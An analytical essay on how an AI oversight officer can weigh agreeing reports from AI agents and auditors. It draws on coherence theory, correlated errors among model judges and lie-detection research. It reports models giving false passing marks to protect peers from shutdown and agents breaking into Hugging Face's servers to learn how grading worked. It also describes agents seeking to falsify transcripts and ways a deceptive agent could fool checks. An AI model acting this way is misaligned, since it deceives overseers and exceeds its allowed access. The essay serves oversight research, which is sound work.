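Each reviewer approves half of the safe experiments and half of the unsafe ones, so a single approval is not evidence either way. Two approvals are twice as likely if the experiment is safe than if it is unsafe, so together they are evidence of safety. But two refusals are also twice as likely if the experiment is safe, and it would be absurd to treat them as evidence of safety.

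Huemer noticed this problem and changed the other condition. He now counts a report as worthless if it makes no difference when the second witness fails to back it up. This removes the absurdity but concedes Lewis's point in a different form. If an approval makes a difference only when the other reviewer agrees, then an approval heard first must already be worth a little, because the other reviewer might agree. Huemer still doesn't find coherentism plausible. Neither version of his reply would help an officer who had no reason to give any weight to a single report.

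Small details are a more promising source of evidence. Duddy (2013), in *Reconciling probability theory and coherentism*, shows that the negative results don't apply when witnesses also agree on incidental details. *Relative plausibility versus probabilism* (2026), on proof in court, makes a similar point. A strange story that would clear the defendant may look invented when one witness tells it. If a second, independent witness tells the same story, the combined testimony can be stronger than the sum of the two accounts' separate strengths, because two liars would be very unlikely to invent it separately.

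So if two agents mention that the third run of experiment 412 paused for 11 minutes, the officer has good reason to think that their reports share a source. That source could be the experiment or a file that both agents read, and the officer can't tell which from this detail.

Poston (2021), in *Coherence & Confirmation*, argues that coherence can change what earlier evidence means. One night he saw an odd shadow in his young son's room and ignored it. The boy later said something like "snake", and a few days afterwards his older sister said it too. Both children often pretended to see animals, so neither remark alone meant anything to Poston. When he connected the three events, he emptied the room and found a snake.

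Poston holds that the proof shows only that the single reports must eventually carry some weight, not that they must have changed our beliefs before we noticed how they fitted together. Critics answer that a perfect reasoner would have become very slightly more suspicious at the first shadow. They may be right, but real overseers aren't perfect reasoners, and Poston's story is a good reason to keep a list of small oddities that seem harmless at the time.

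### Whether a better fit makes a story more likely

Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann proved in 2003 that no measure of coherence can guarantee that a more coherent set of reports is more likely to be true, even if the officer's sources are independent and somewhat credible and everything else is equal. Olsson proved a similar result in a different way in 2005.

To see how this can happen, take one popular measure, which Shogenji proposed in 1999. It compares the probability that two claims are both true with what that probability would be if the claims had nothing to do with each other:

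coherence = P(A and B) ÷ (P(A) × P(B))

When two witnesses both name the same one of ten suspects, the measure gives 10. When they name the same one of two suspects, it gives 2, because the agreement is less striking. Now suppose, as in one of Olsson's models, that either both witnesses are perfectly reliable or both are guessing:

| Chance that both witnesses are reliable | Chance they are right, ten suspects | Chance they are right, two suspects |
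|---|---|---|
| 5% | 41% | 55% |
| 50% | 92% | 83% |

The more striking agreement is more likely to be true if the witnesses are probably reliable, but less likely if they are probably guessing. An officer would therefore have to know roughly how reliable the sources were before learning much from how well their reports fitted together.

Critics mostly object to how the theorists kept "everything else" equal. In a review of Olsson's book *Against Coherence*, Huemer (2006) argues that a fair comparison should also fix how probable each claim was at the start. The comparison of ten suspects with two would then be unfair, and on Shogenji's measure greater coherence would always mean a greater chance of truth. Gregory Wheeler questions the assumption of independence and suggests asking whether coherence shows that the *sources* are reliable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy,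 some measures of coherence do indicate reliability in a typical case, but Stefan Schubert has proved that none does in every case. In computer simulations by Staffan Angere, the more coherent set was usually the more probable one.

In *Why Coherence Matters*, Hartmann and Trpin (2023) argue that coherence is probably our best guide to truth when we have no more direct evidence. In their example, three studies find that glaciers are melting, sea levels are rising and the sea surface is getting warmer. These findings are more believable together than they would be if the second study had found falling sea levels. That seems right for climate scientists with separate instruments. But Hartmann and Trpin assume that the sources are independent and partly reliable, and the officer is still trying to find out whether they are.

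It's also easy to make a story more coherent by adding to it. If one person tells you that Tweety is a bird and another that Tweety can't fly, the two reports seem to conflict until a third person tells you that Tweety is a penguin. Peter Klein and Ted Warfield pointed out in 1994 that additions like this increase coherence but give the story one more way to be false. Bovens and Olsson replied that the longer story can still be more probable once we account for the additional source's report.

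At the laboratory, an agent might report that experiment 412 used twice the expected computing time. Another agent might then explain that the first run crashed. If the second agent has seen separate evidence of a crash, its explanation should reassure the officer. If it has only read the first report and guessed at a cause, its explanation makes the file look better but gives the officer no new evidence.

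Olsson concludes that a lack of coherence is more useful to know about than its presence. Coherent reports may be true or come from a careful liar, but two reports that contradict each other can't both be true. If spot checks find contradictions at the same rates as repeated experiments find disagreements (2% in an honest laboratory and 20% in a deceptive one), a contradiction again raises the officer's suspicion from 5% to 34%, while a check that finds nothing lowers it only to about 4%. The officer also learns from a contradiction where to look next, though not which of the two reports is false.

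### Ten reviewers who all approve

Perfect agreement can be worse evidence than partial agreement. Suppose ten AI reviewers assess an experiment, and each approves it 90% of the time if it is safe and 20% of the time if it isn't. If their errors are independent, each approval has a likelihood ratio of 4.5, and ten approvals have a ratio of 4.5^10, or about 3.4 million, which would be enough to settle almost any question.

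Now add a 5% chance that a single controller makes all ten approve whatever the facts are. The controller could be a deceptive agent, but it could also be a badly worded instruction that all ten reviewers received. The calculation becomes:

- If the experiment is safe, all ten approve with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.9¹⁰, which is about 0.381.
- If it is unsafe, all ten approve with probability 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2¹⁰, which is about 0.050.
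- The likelihood ratio is 0.381 ÷ 0.050, or about 7.6.

A small chance of common control has reduced 3.4 million to less than 8. More reviewers would make it worse:

| Number of reviewers, all approving | Likelihood ratio if independent | Likelihood ratio with a 5% chance of a controller |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.5 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 20 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 410 | 13.1 |
| 10 | 3.4 million | 7.6 |
| 20 | 12 trillion | 3.3 |

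The evidence is strongest with four reviewers and weakens as more are added, because honest reviewers make mistakes. Ten independent reviewers would all approve a safe experiment only about 35% of the time, and 20 only about 12%. A controller produces unanimous approval every time, so a longer run of approvals is more likely to be a controller's work. If the officer begins with even odds that the experiment is safe, ten approvals raise the probability of a controller from 5% to about 23%.

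Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016), in *Too good to be true*, found the same effect in police line-ups. In earlier experiments, witnesses had failed to pick out the culprit 48% of the time, and the researchers estimated that witnesses would pick an innocent suspect about 13% of the time. The researchers then assumed that one line-up in 100 is biased, perhaps because the suspect stands out, so that witnesses choose the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. If guilt and innocence are equally likely at the start, no number of unanimous witnesses could then make guilt 95% certain. If only one line-up in 10,000 is biased, confidence in guilt is highest with five unanimous witnesses, and ten are weaker evidence than three.

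Gunn and colleagues connect this with a rule in ancient Jewish law. A court of 23 judges tried ordinary capital cases, and if all 23 voted to convict, the defendant went free. The Talmud explains the rule by the need to wait a day in case someone thought of a new point for the defence. Gunn and colleagues argue that the rule also makes statistical sense, because unanimity suggests that something has gone wrong with the trial.

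In the example with ten reviewers, a single refusal would be very reassuring because the controller makes everyone approve. One refusal therefore rules the controller out, and the other nine approvals regain their full weight as evidence. Nine approvals and one refusal have a likelihood ratio of about 95,000. But a clever controller would occasionally arrange a refusal. If it did so half the time, the ratio would fall to about 16, so an officer should give less weight to a lone refusal that a deceiver could have planted.

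The chance of common control matters much more here than the number of reviewers. Doubling the reviewers from 10 to 20 cuts the likelihood ratio from 7.6 to 3.3, while reducing the chance of common control from 5% to 1% raises it to about 36. A laboratory with money for checking would do better to keep its reviewers separate than to hire more.

### How people lie together

Psychologists have tested whether people who lie together contradict each other. Granhag, Strömwall and Jonsson (2003), in *Partners in crime*, interviewed ten pairs of people who had a true alibi and ten pairs who had invented one, questioning each person twice. The liars agreed with their partners more than the truth-tellers did, and individual liars were as consistent between interviews as individual truth-tellers.

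Granhag and colleagues had predicted this. They think liars repeat an agreed story, whereas truth-tellers reconstruct the event from memory each time. This contradicts what professional lie-catchers believe and what the lie-detection literature had recommended. The experiment was small, but Sakrisvold, Granhag and Mac Giolla (2017), in *Partners under pressure*, also found lying pairs considerably more consistent than honest ones.

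Preparation explains much of the difference. In *Getting into the Minds of Pairs of Liars and Truth Tellers*, Vrij, Mann and colleagues (2010) took 20 pairs of students to a restaurant for lunch. Another 20 pairs took £10 from a purse and had to pretend they had been at lunch. Everyone had ten minutes with their partner before being interviewed separately. They were each promised £10 if the interviewer believed them. Of the 40 liars, 26 prepared a strategy, compared with 12 of the 40 truth-tellers. Most of the truth-tellers thought they didn't need one. The liars worked on matching their stories and agreed on answers to likely questions. Four of them decided to be vague so that they wouldn't contradict each other.

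The interviewers' best method was to ask about things the liars hadn't prepared for. Vrij, Leal and colleagues (2009), in *Outsmarting the Liars*, began with questions anyone would expect. They then asked where things were in the restaurant and when things had happened, and had each person draw the layout. The results supported their prediction that liars would match each other less well than truth-tellers, but only on the unexpected questions. According to the summary in *What’s a good trick for outsmarting liars?* (2011), up to 80% of liars and truth-tellers could be classified correctly from their answers to those questions, and the drawings worked especially well.

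An accuracy of 80% is useful but far from conclusive. If the test is equally good at spotting liars and truth-tellers, a result that indicates lying has a likelihood ratio of 4, which would raise the officer's suspicion from 5% to about 17%. Comparing the answers carefully also works better than relying on a general impression. In *Deception among pairs* (Strömwall, Granhag and Jonsson, 2003), 120 students judged ten honest and ten lying pairs with only modest accuracy.

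Later studies complicate this view. *Come lie with me*, a thesis on deception by groups, concludes that the difference between honest and lying pairs depends on how noticeable the details are and on how researchers measure consistency. *Strategic Interviewing to Detect Deception* describes an experiment in which liars contradicted themselves across repeated interviews more than truth-tellers did. The interviewers asked focused questions, demanded quick answers and gave no warning of a second interview. But questions about minor details exposed the liars no better than questions about the main events. *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts* points out that liars who hear about the method can prepare minor details too.

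An officer who treats every disagreement as a sign of lying would therefore suspect the wrong people. Honest reporters disagree a little even on expected questions, where liars may match perfectly. On unexpected questions, honest reporters can still try to remember the event, while liars have to guess what their partner will invent. The officer needs to know how often honest agents disagree on each kind of question before drawing much from agreement or disagreement.

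### Questioning AI agents separately

The officer could try the same method on two agents that worked on experiment 412, but it would work only if they couldn't share their answers. Separate *instances*, or running copies, of a model have the same training, but none can see what another has just been asked unless the laboratory connects them. If two instances share a memory, such as a common notes file, the first can write down its answer and the second can read it. The officer would then learn almost nothing from their agreement, even on the strangest question. Huemer wanted to exclude this case, in which one witness asks another what to say and then says it.

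The officer can keep the agents apart by freezing the records before the interviews, preventing the agents from writing to any shared file, and questioning both at the same time. The agents are then in roughly the same position as the students in separate interview rooms.

Two instances of one model are still more alike than two students. If they have to invent the colour of a tablecloth, they may choose the same one because their training makes it the obvious answer. The officer can measure this by asking several separate instances to make up a report on an imaginary experiment. If their inventions match on a certain kind of detail 60% of the time, then agreement on that kind of detail in a real case has a likelihood ratio of at most 1.7 in favour of honesty.

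Researchers have already found some misreporting by comparing what models write with what they do, including in Fable 5.2's descriptions of its code and Mythos 5's answers about its attacks. They might have found nothing wrong in either case if they had only compared the model's statements with each other.

Agreement among agents has proved less reliable. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents drew on a shared feed of evidence. They accepted a rumour more than half the time, both when the group decided by majority vote and when a judge who could see the original material reviewed the matter. Agents that give different explanations can still rely on the same unverified connection between facts, and that shared origin becomes harder to see as they summarise and pass on one another's reports. The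 study recommends recording which evidence supports a conclusion and which connections an agent has added. Such a record would help the officer, as long as the agents under suspicion didn't write it.

AI agents also have advantages over human liars. A person has to remember a false story, while an agent can search every document in the laboratory for contradictions before it files a report. Some lies hardly need coordinating. If every agent adds three points to every test score, separate instances will give matching answers to questions that none of them foresaw, because each can work out the false score from the true one.

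An agent could also run an easier experiment and report it as experiment 412. Nearly every detail in the report would be true of the easier experiment, so the agent could answer questions about timing, equipment and files without inventing anything. Wartime intelligence services similarly mixed truth and falsehood when they had double agents send the enemy mostly accurate reports. The officer would have to ask whether the agent ran the right experiment, and agreement among the details could not settle that.

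AI can help the officer too, by coming up with thousands of unexpected questions and comparing the answers. If an AI questioner reports that two logs list different experiments on the same machine at the same time, the officer can check both logs directly.

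## Whether several AI systems are independent sources

Because copies of one model may invent the same false details, the officer could have models from rival developers check one another instead. Competing companies train their models separately, and none of them benefits from hiding another's faults. If a quirk in one model's training makes it miss a lie, a model without that quirk should catch it. If the officer uses three auditors from different developers, and each has an unrelated 5% chance of being deceptive, all three will be deceptive in only one case out of 8,000. A single honest auditor might be enough to expose the other two.

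Rivals should also catch one another's honest mistakes. In 1785 the French mathematician Condorcet published what we now call the jury theorem. If each voter is right more often than wrong and votes independently, a majority vote becomes almost certain to be right as the number of voters grows. For example, if independent reviewers are each right 70% of the time on yes-or-no questions, a majority vote among nine of them is right about 90% of the time, and among 25 about 98%. Some evidence suggests that this works for AI. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Verga and colleagues in which panels of smaller, varied models did better than a single large one on six datasets.

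Both arguments assume that the systems are independent, but they may rely on the same evidence, make the same mistakes or favour the same outcome. Each problem needs its own remedy. For example, adding a model doesn't help if it reads the same false log as the others, and a new log helps only if at least one model reads it correctly.

### Many reports from one piece of evidence

The number of reports can differ from the number of pieces of evidence behind them. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) gives the example of two groups of three analysts, all of whom predict that a firm will default on its debts. In the first group, one analyst has read the firm's accounts, another has seen its payment records, and the third has interviewed its suppliers. In the second, each analyst makes a different argument, but all three got their information from one credit-rating report. Someone who only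 counted reports would trust both groups equally.

In 2004, Franz Dietrich and Christian List worked out how shared evidence changes Condorcet's theorem. In their model, jurors can't see directly whether the defendant is guilty, and each independently interprets the same body of evidence. As the jury grows, its majority becomes almost certain to interpret the evidence correctly, but the evidence itself may be misleading. Suppose it points the wrong way in 10% of cases, and each juror reads it correctly 80% of the time. One juror will then reach the right verdict 74% of the time and a majority of 11 about 89% of the time, but no jury can do better than 90%.

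AI auditors who read the agents' logs are in the same position as these jurors. Ten excellent auditors will almost certainly agree on what the log of experiment 412 contains, but if the log is false, they will all be wrong about the experiment.

Bara calls a report that adds no information an *epistemic Sybil*, after the *Sybil attack*, in which one participant in a computer network pretends to be many. The definition is:

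I(Θ; Z | R) = 0

Here Θ is the truth about the matter, R is the set of reports the officer already has, and Z is a new report. The expression on the left measures how much someone who already knew R would learn about Θ from Z. Even an honest summary or translation of an earlier report can be an epistemic Sybil.

Bara proves that nobody can reliably recognise epistemic Sybils from the reports alone. The idea of the proof is simple:

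1. An experiment is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and each of two reviewers is right 70% of the time.
2. Both reviewers report that it is safe.
3. If the second reviewer copied the first, the probability that the experiment is safe is 70%.
4. If the second reviewer judged independently, the probability is 0.7² ÷ (0.7² + 0.3²), or about 84.5%.
5. The officer sees the same two reports in both cases, so any rule that uses only the reports must give the same answer in both. The best compromise is about 77%, which is wrong by 7 percentage points either way.

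The officer in this proof even knows how accurate each reviewer is. A real officer usually wouldn't, which makes the problem harder.

To see how much harm this could do in practice, Bara gave a small language model short, slightly inaccurate memos about fictional companies. The model had to work out each company's total revenue from three other figures in its memo. A simple program then combined the model's estimates into a range that was supposed to contain the true revenue 95% of the time. The range contained it 94.0% of the time with one estimate per company, but only 26.3% of the time with 32 estimates from the same memo. The ranges were far too narrow because the program treated 32 readings of one memo as 32 independent pieces of evidence.

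A second program, which accounted for the estimates coming from one memo, kept its coverage at 0.850 or above. When 16 estimates came from 16 different memos, both programs had coverage of 0.927. Having many reports therefore did no harm as long as each one had its own evidence.

Reading a source again can still be useful, because a second reader may notice what the first one missed. But there is a limit to how much it can help. If the readers' mistakes are independent, the variance of their average error is:

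variance of source's error + (variance of one reader's error ÷ number of readers)

Adding readers shrinks the second term but not the first. In Bara's experiment, the readers' mistakes weren't independent either. If they had been, averaging 32 readings should have reduced the typical error from about 87 to 52, for companies with an average revenue of 500. The actual error fell only from about 96 to 87, because the model tended to misread a memo in the same way each time.

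The wording of the reports was a poor guide to where they came from. Bara tested a program that estimated the number of sources by grouping similar explanations. When Bara rewrote the explanations in varied vocabulary, the program counted about 1.4 more sources on average. Using four memos instead of one changed its count by only 0.04. The rewriting was deliberately artificial, and the experiment used one small model and one kind of document, so the numbers may be quite different in a real laboratory, although the proof still applies there.

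Even an honest record of the evidence behind each report would not be enough, because, as Bara points out, reports with separate origins aren't always independent. For example, two sensors can suffer from the same interference. Two language models that read different documents also draw on their training, much of which may be the same.

### Mistakes that rival models share

Engineers faced the same problem with critical software, which they sometimes make safer by having several teams write the same program separately and letting the programs vote. In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether programs written this way fail independently. They used 27 versions of a program for a simple anti-missile system, which students at two American universities had written separately from the same specification. Most versions were very reliable. But in a million tests, two or more versions failed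 on the same test 1,255 times, far more often than if their failures had been independent, and as many as eight failed together. Some parts of the problem were harder than others, and programmers working separately made mistakes on the same parts.

There is a standard way to measure how much shared mistakes weaken a panel of judges. Suppose the judges' errors each have variance v, and the average correlation between two judges' errors is r. A correlation of 0 means that one judge's errors tell you nothing about another's, and 1 means that the judges are always wrong together. The average error of n judges then has variance (v ÷ n) × (1 + (n − 1)r). The average error of m independent judges has variance v ÷ m. Setting the two equal gives the *effective number* of judges:

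effective number = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Kohli applied this formula to nine models from seven families. The models judged whether the first sentence in a pair implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The correct answer was the one most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for its best member. If the errors had been independent, the majority should have been right about 94% of the time.

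The judges tended to be wrong on the same questions. All nine were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 questions, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. When the judges were unanimous, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with the 99.99% expected if they were independent. More sophisticated ways of combining the votes closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when they used the correct answers.

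In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) used five small models, each with two different prompts, as ten judges choosing the better of two answers. The average correlation between judges was about 0.21, so the ten were equivalent to about 3.5 independent judges (10 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.21)).

In the earlier example, each of the ten auditors was half as likely to approve a false report as an honest one. If they were independent, ten approvals would reduce the officer's suspicion from 5% to about 0.005%. If the ten are worth only 3.5 independent auditors, the suspicion falls only to about 0.5%. This is a rough guide, because the formula describes how precise an average is, not how much evidence a particular set of votes provides. Hossain and colleagues also warn that the formula doesn't predict how accurate a majority will be, or mean that three or four judges could replace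 the ten.

Adding judges soon stops helping, because the effective number can never exceed 1 ÷ r. For Kohli's models that limit is about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found that 32 judges provided about two effective votes on similar questions. *SynthAVE* (2026), which used AI judges to check product data for online shops, found that 21 model-prompt combinations counted as about 2.6 independent judges. The judges' errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so using different families helped, but not much.

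Better judges may also be less independent. Hossain and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and xAI's Grok 4.5, rivals that the officer might hope would expose one another. The models were correct about 92% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. Two independent auditors who each miss 8% of problems would both miss about 0.6% of them. At 7.7 times that rate, they would both miss about 5%, so the second would catch fewer than half of the problems that the first missed.

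| Panel | Number of judges | Average correlation of errors | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models from seven families (Kohli) | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |
| Five small models with two prompts each (Hossain and colleagues) | 10 | 0.21 | 3.5 |
| Models and prompts for product data (*SynthAVE*) | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 (Hossain and colleagues) | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |

In an earlier study of more than 350 models, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Garg and colleagues found the same pattern. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had chosen at random. Errors were more similar between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even those from different companies.

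*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) compared 130 models from different developers and also found that mistakes became more alike as models improved. After adjusting for the models' accuracy, it still found that AI judges gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own. One judge from the Qwen family estimated that a smaller Qwen model was right 71% of the time and a rival Llama model 67%, but on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model had scored 41% and the Llama model 51%. A judge that shares a model's mistake will mark the wrong answer as correct, so this result doesn't require deliberate favoritism.

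Goel and colleagues studied multiple-choice questions and couldn't establish what makes models' errors converge. Difficult questions explained only a little of the trend. Some of the shared "errors" may also be mistakes in the answer key. If 4% of the answers in a yes-or-no key are wrong, and each judge is truly wrong 4% of the time, independently of the others, the judges will appear about 92% accurate. Their apparent errors will have a correlation of about 0.46, although their real errors are uncorrelated. Hossain and colleagues changed up to 10% of the answers in their key at random, and the correlation for the ten weaker judges barely changed. But a few wrong answers distort the correlation much more for judges that are nearly always right, so the figure of 0.56 may be too high.

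An officer can't assume that two AI systems will make different mistakes just because they work differently. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language models with *decision models*, which give a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. When one decision model, Jev, was wrong but very confident, the language models gave the same verdict 96.0% of the time. Independent errors would have matched about 50% of the time. Here too, part of the agreement may come from the labels, since the AI judges may have followed a different marking convention from the human judges.

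### Models that protect other models

Models could also give the same false report because they all favour the same outcome. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* describes tests for one such aim, keeping another AI model from being shut down. Kahn (2026) reports in *AI models will secretly scheme to protect other AI models* that the researchers gave a model a job at a fictional company, either assessing a second model or managing its files. If it did the job properly, the company would shut the second model down. The first model learned from company documents how the two had worked together, but nobody asked it to protect the second.

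All eight models in the study sometimes did so anyway, in some cases by giving passing marks to work that should have failed. Some marked accurately only when they thought people were watching. The models did this most for models they had cooperated well with, but also for some that had been uncooperative. Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 instead refused such tasks openly and argued that the other model deserved an appeal. An overseer can deal with an open refusal much more easily than with a false mark.

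Some rates were very high. Google's Gemini 3 Flash interfered with the shutdown of a friendly model in 99.7% of trials, but that figure comes from one task and isn't a rate of false reporting. The researchers also designed every task so that honest work would lead to a shutdown, a situation that may be rare in ordinary use. Other researchers repeated the main experiments on five of the models and found the same general pattern, though some rates differed considerably.

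Nobody knows why the models do this. Kahn lists several explanations from the researchers, including role-play, patterns in the training data and safety training that taught the models too broad an idea of harm. Fortune (2026) quotes their suggestion of "something resembling AI solidarity". Later tests make that less likely. When researchers replaced the second model with a human employee who would lose their job, four models protected the person about as much as they had protected the AI. The models may be reluctant to harm any colleague, human or AI. That would be more reassuring than loyalty among machines, but the officer would receive a false report either way.

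There is also good evidence that AI judges don't automatically favour their own developer's models. *Pressure Reveals Character* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro score about 450 transcripts of AI behaviour. All three gave Claude models higher scores than other models, by similar amounts. After an adjustment for how generously each judge marked, Claude's bias towards its own family was only 0.01 points on a five-point scale. The study can't rule out a bias that all three judges share, because it measured each judge against the other two. It also provides little evidence about what judges do when a low score would have serious consequences for the model they are marking.

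The experiments on protecting other models tested one reviewer at a time, so they didn't show several reviewers agreeing on a false account. But if the same situation leads each reviewer to protect another model, they will all give the same false report.

Rival companies can train their models in similar ways, which weakens the argument that three deceptive auditors from such companies would be a one-in-8,000 coincidence. Suppose half of each auditor's 5% chance of being deceptive comes from a training method that all three developers use, and that the method affects either all of the auditors or none. All three will then be deceptive in at least one case out of 40.

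### Why ordinary questions can give false reassurance

A low correlation between auditors' errors on a test does not establish that the auditors are independent. The correlation is an average over all the test questions, and it may be higher on the few questions that matter most.

Suppose ten auditors each review the week's 1,000 reports. They make independent mistakes 5% of the time on 997 ordinary reports. The other three reports hide serious failures, and all ten auditors always approve them. The average correlation of their errors over the week is only about 0.05, so the formula gives an effective number of about 6.7, even though the ten approvals are worthless as evidence on the three reports that hide failures. If the officer tests the auditors only on ordinary reports, the correlation is zero and all ten seem fully independent.

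Checking 100 reports at random, rather than ten, would still miss all three false ones about 73% of the time. Errors shared by a few auditors can also lower the average correlation between auditors' errors. When Hossain and colleagues concentrated failures in a smaller group of judges, that group's errors became less like everyone else's, so the measured correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable.

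The same thing can happen without deception. All ten auditors might misunderstand a rare type of experiment because their training contained the same wrong explanation of it. An officer who found the three approvals would know that the auditors weren't independent on those reports, but would need other evidence to tell whether they shared a mistake or an aim.

### Making sources more independent

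The officer still has reason to use more than one auditor. In *SynthAVE*, the panel did better than any of its members, even though its 21 judges were equivalent to fewer than three independent ones. Independence is also a matter of degree, so the officer can try to make the auditors more independent.

Giving auditors separate evidence probably helps most. If one auditor reads the experiment's log, another reads measurements from the machine that ran it, and a third examines the original output files, a false log can't mislead all three. Ten auditors who read only the log don't have that protection, however different they are. But if the agents can edit the measurements and the output files as well as the log, the three auditors still depend on the same agents.

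When choosing auditors, the officer should also consider how their mistakes differ, as well as how accurate they are. When Hossain and colleagues added five small models to six leading ones, the effective number rose from 1.9 to 3.8, because the two groups tended to make different mistakes. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* likewise found that replacing at most two of the six most accurate models with models ranked 15th or lower made some panels both more accurate and more independent. But independence isn't the only goal. On one of Hossain and colleagues' tests, the mixed panel of 11 was right 91.5% of the time, while the three rivals from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were right 93.3% of the time.

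Auditors should work without seeing one another's verdicts. *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) found that judges marked an identical answer differently when told what other AI systems had answered, and that some raised the mark while others lowered it. The officer can also avoid telling auditors what will happen to an agent whose work fails, which removes one reason for them to protect it.

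To find out how well these measures work, the officer needs questions whose answers people already know. Agreement among auditors isn't enough, because Bara's proof shows that copying and independent confirmation can look identical. The officer could use the repeated experiments, and could also write some false reports and mix them in with the rest. The test would go like this:

1. Each auditor judges every test report separately.
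2. The officer records which reports each auditor got wrong.
3. For each pair of auditors, the officer calculates the correlation between their errors.
4. The officer puts the average correlation into the formula for the effective number.

Suppose the officer plants 100 false reports and two auditors each miss 20. If their errors were independent, they would both miss about four reports. If they both miss 12, the correlation is 0.5 and the pair is worth about 1.3 independent auditors. The officer can calculate this without knowing why the auditors make the same mistakes.

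People should write the answer key for a test of AI auditors, or at least check it carefully. An AI-written key could contain the same mistakes the auditors make, and the test would then count those mistakes as correct answers. *RoPoLL* (2026) compared 13 AI judges on several datasets. The correlation between the judges' scores averaged 0.49 on two datasets with human labels and 0.71 on one labelled by OpenAI's GPT-4. These are correlations between scores, not errors, and the datasets may differ in other ways.

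The officer should test important kinds of report separately, so that thousands of routine ones don't hide a problem. To look for shared aims, the officer could give auditors two versions of the same false report, one where a failing mark has no consequences and one where it would lead the laboratory to retire the agent that wrote the report. If several auditors approve the second version more often, their approvals can't count as independent evidence when an agent's future is at stake. If there is no difference, the result is less informative, because the auditors may have recognised the test.

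## Cases where investigators relied on a compromised source

Overseers can't always test their AI auditors before they need them. In the summer of 2026, three researchers spent six days at OpenAI working out what hundreds of misbehaving agents had done. They had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although some of those agents were copies of Sol.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes what three investigators found and how much they trusted their findings. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra work for METR. Ryan Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, which studies how to use AI systems safely even if they can't be trusted.

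### The attack on Hugging Face

In July OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises. Each agent had to break into a program through one particular flaw, but ExploitGym estimates that 30% to 40% of the exercises are impossible. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them came to share a message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. Many of these agents had impossible exercises and wanted to trick the program that would mark their work.

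About 700 agents joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mainly to learn how the marking worked. They broke into its servers and accessed private data. Sol accounted for about 5% of the agents, and an unreleased research model accounted for nearly all the rest.

OpenAI keeps a transcript of each agent's actions and written reasoning. The agents believed that an automated marker would read their actions to check for cheating, although OpenAI had set up no such marker. Because of this belief, at least 20% of the agents in the investigators' data showed a clear interest in falsifying their own transcripts to deceive the marker. The investigators found little sign that the agents were trying to hide anything from people.

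The agents seem to have assumed that nobody would check their reasoning, and they discussed their cheating there openly. This made the investigation easier, and much of what we know about their motives comes from those passages.

### Reading 1,300 transcripts with Sol

The investigators visited OpenAI three times between 29 July and 16 August. They took no fee but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000. By the end they had about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of the message board. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. Even at one million tokens each, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading full-time would have needed more than 30 years to read them all.

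Sol agents did most of this work instead, often directing subagents. They searched the transcripts for particular kinds of behaviour, classified what they found and picked out passages for the investigators to read. They also wrote well over 1,000 pages of analysis, much of which was hard to follow and didn't highlight the most important findings.

OpenAI controlled the investigators' access to the rest of the evidence. It set the dates they could examine, supplied the transcripts and could remove non-public information from the published report. The investigators couldn't question the research model, which OpenAI had shut down. METR nevertheless praises the company's openness and states that, apart from removals disclosed in the report, OpenAI removed nothing important to METR's conclusions.

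### Errors, charity and possible deception

Sol made mistakes that the investigators didn't notice for some time. One agent left a large amount of data out of an early chart. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigators expect that other errors remain.

Sol also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent it was reading about. One of the attackers had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project, under a harmless-sounding description. The Sol agent that wrote up this episode didn't make clear that the behaviour was deceptive. The investigators had a second Sol agent review the episode, and it suggested that the first might have overstated how concerning the behaviour was, because the other agents on the message board had approved of the behaviour. The second review was less accurate than the first, which is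 a risk when both reviewers are likely to share the same errors.

The investigators had no protection against deliberate deception by Sol. They saw no specific case of it lying, but weren't confident they would have noticed one. Copies of Sol had knowingly helped with the attack, and the investigators worried that reading about the attack might make other copies more inclined to side with the agents.

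I doubt that Sol was covering up everything it could, because it reported many falsified transcript entries that the investigators hadn't known about. An analyst determined to protect the agents would have had good reason to leave these out. But Sol could still have described the main events accurately while consistently choosing examples that made the agents look better. The investigators suspect that something like this happened, whether or not Sol intended it.

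### What the investigators could check

The most useful check compared two separate records, the transcripts and the message board. If the transcripts were complete, they should include the agent behind every message, so the investigators could pick messages at random and look for the agents that wrote them.

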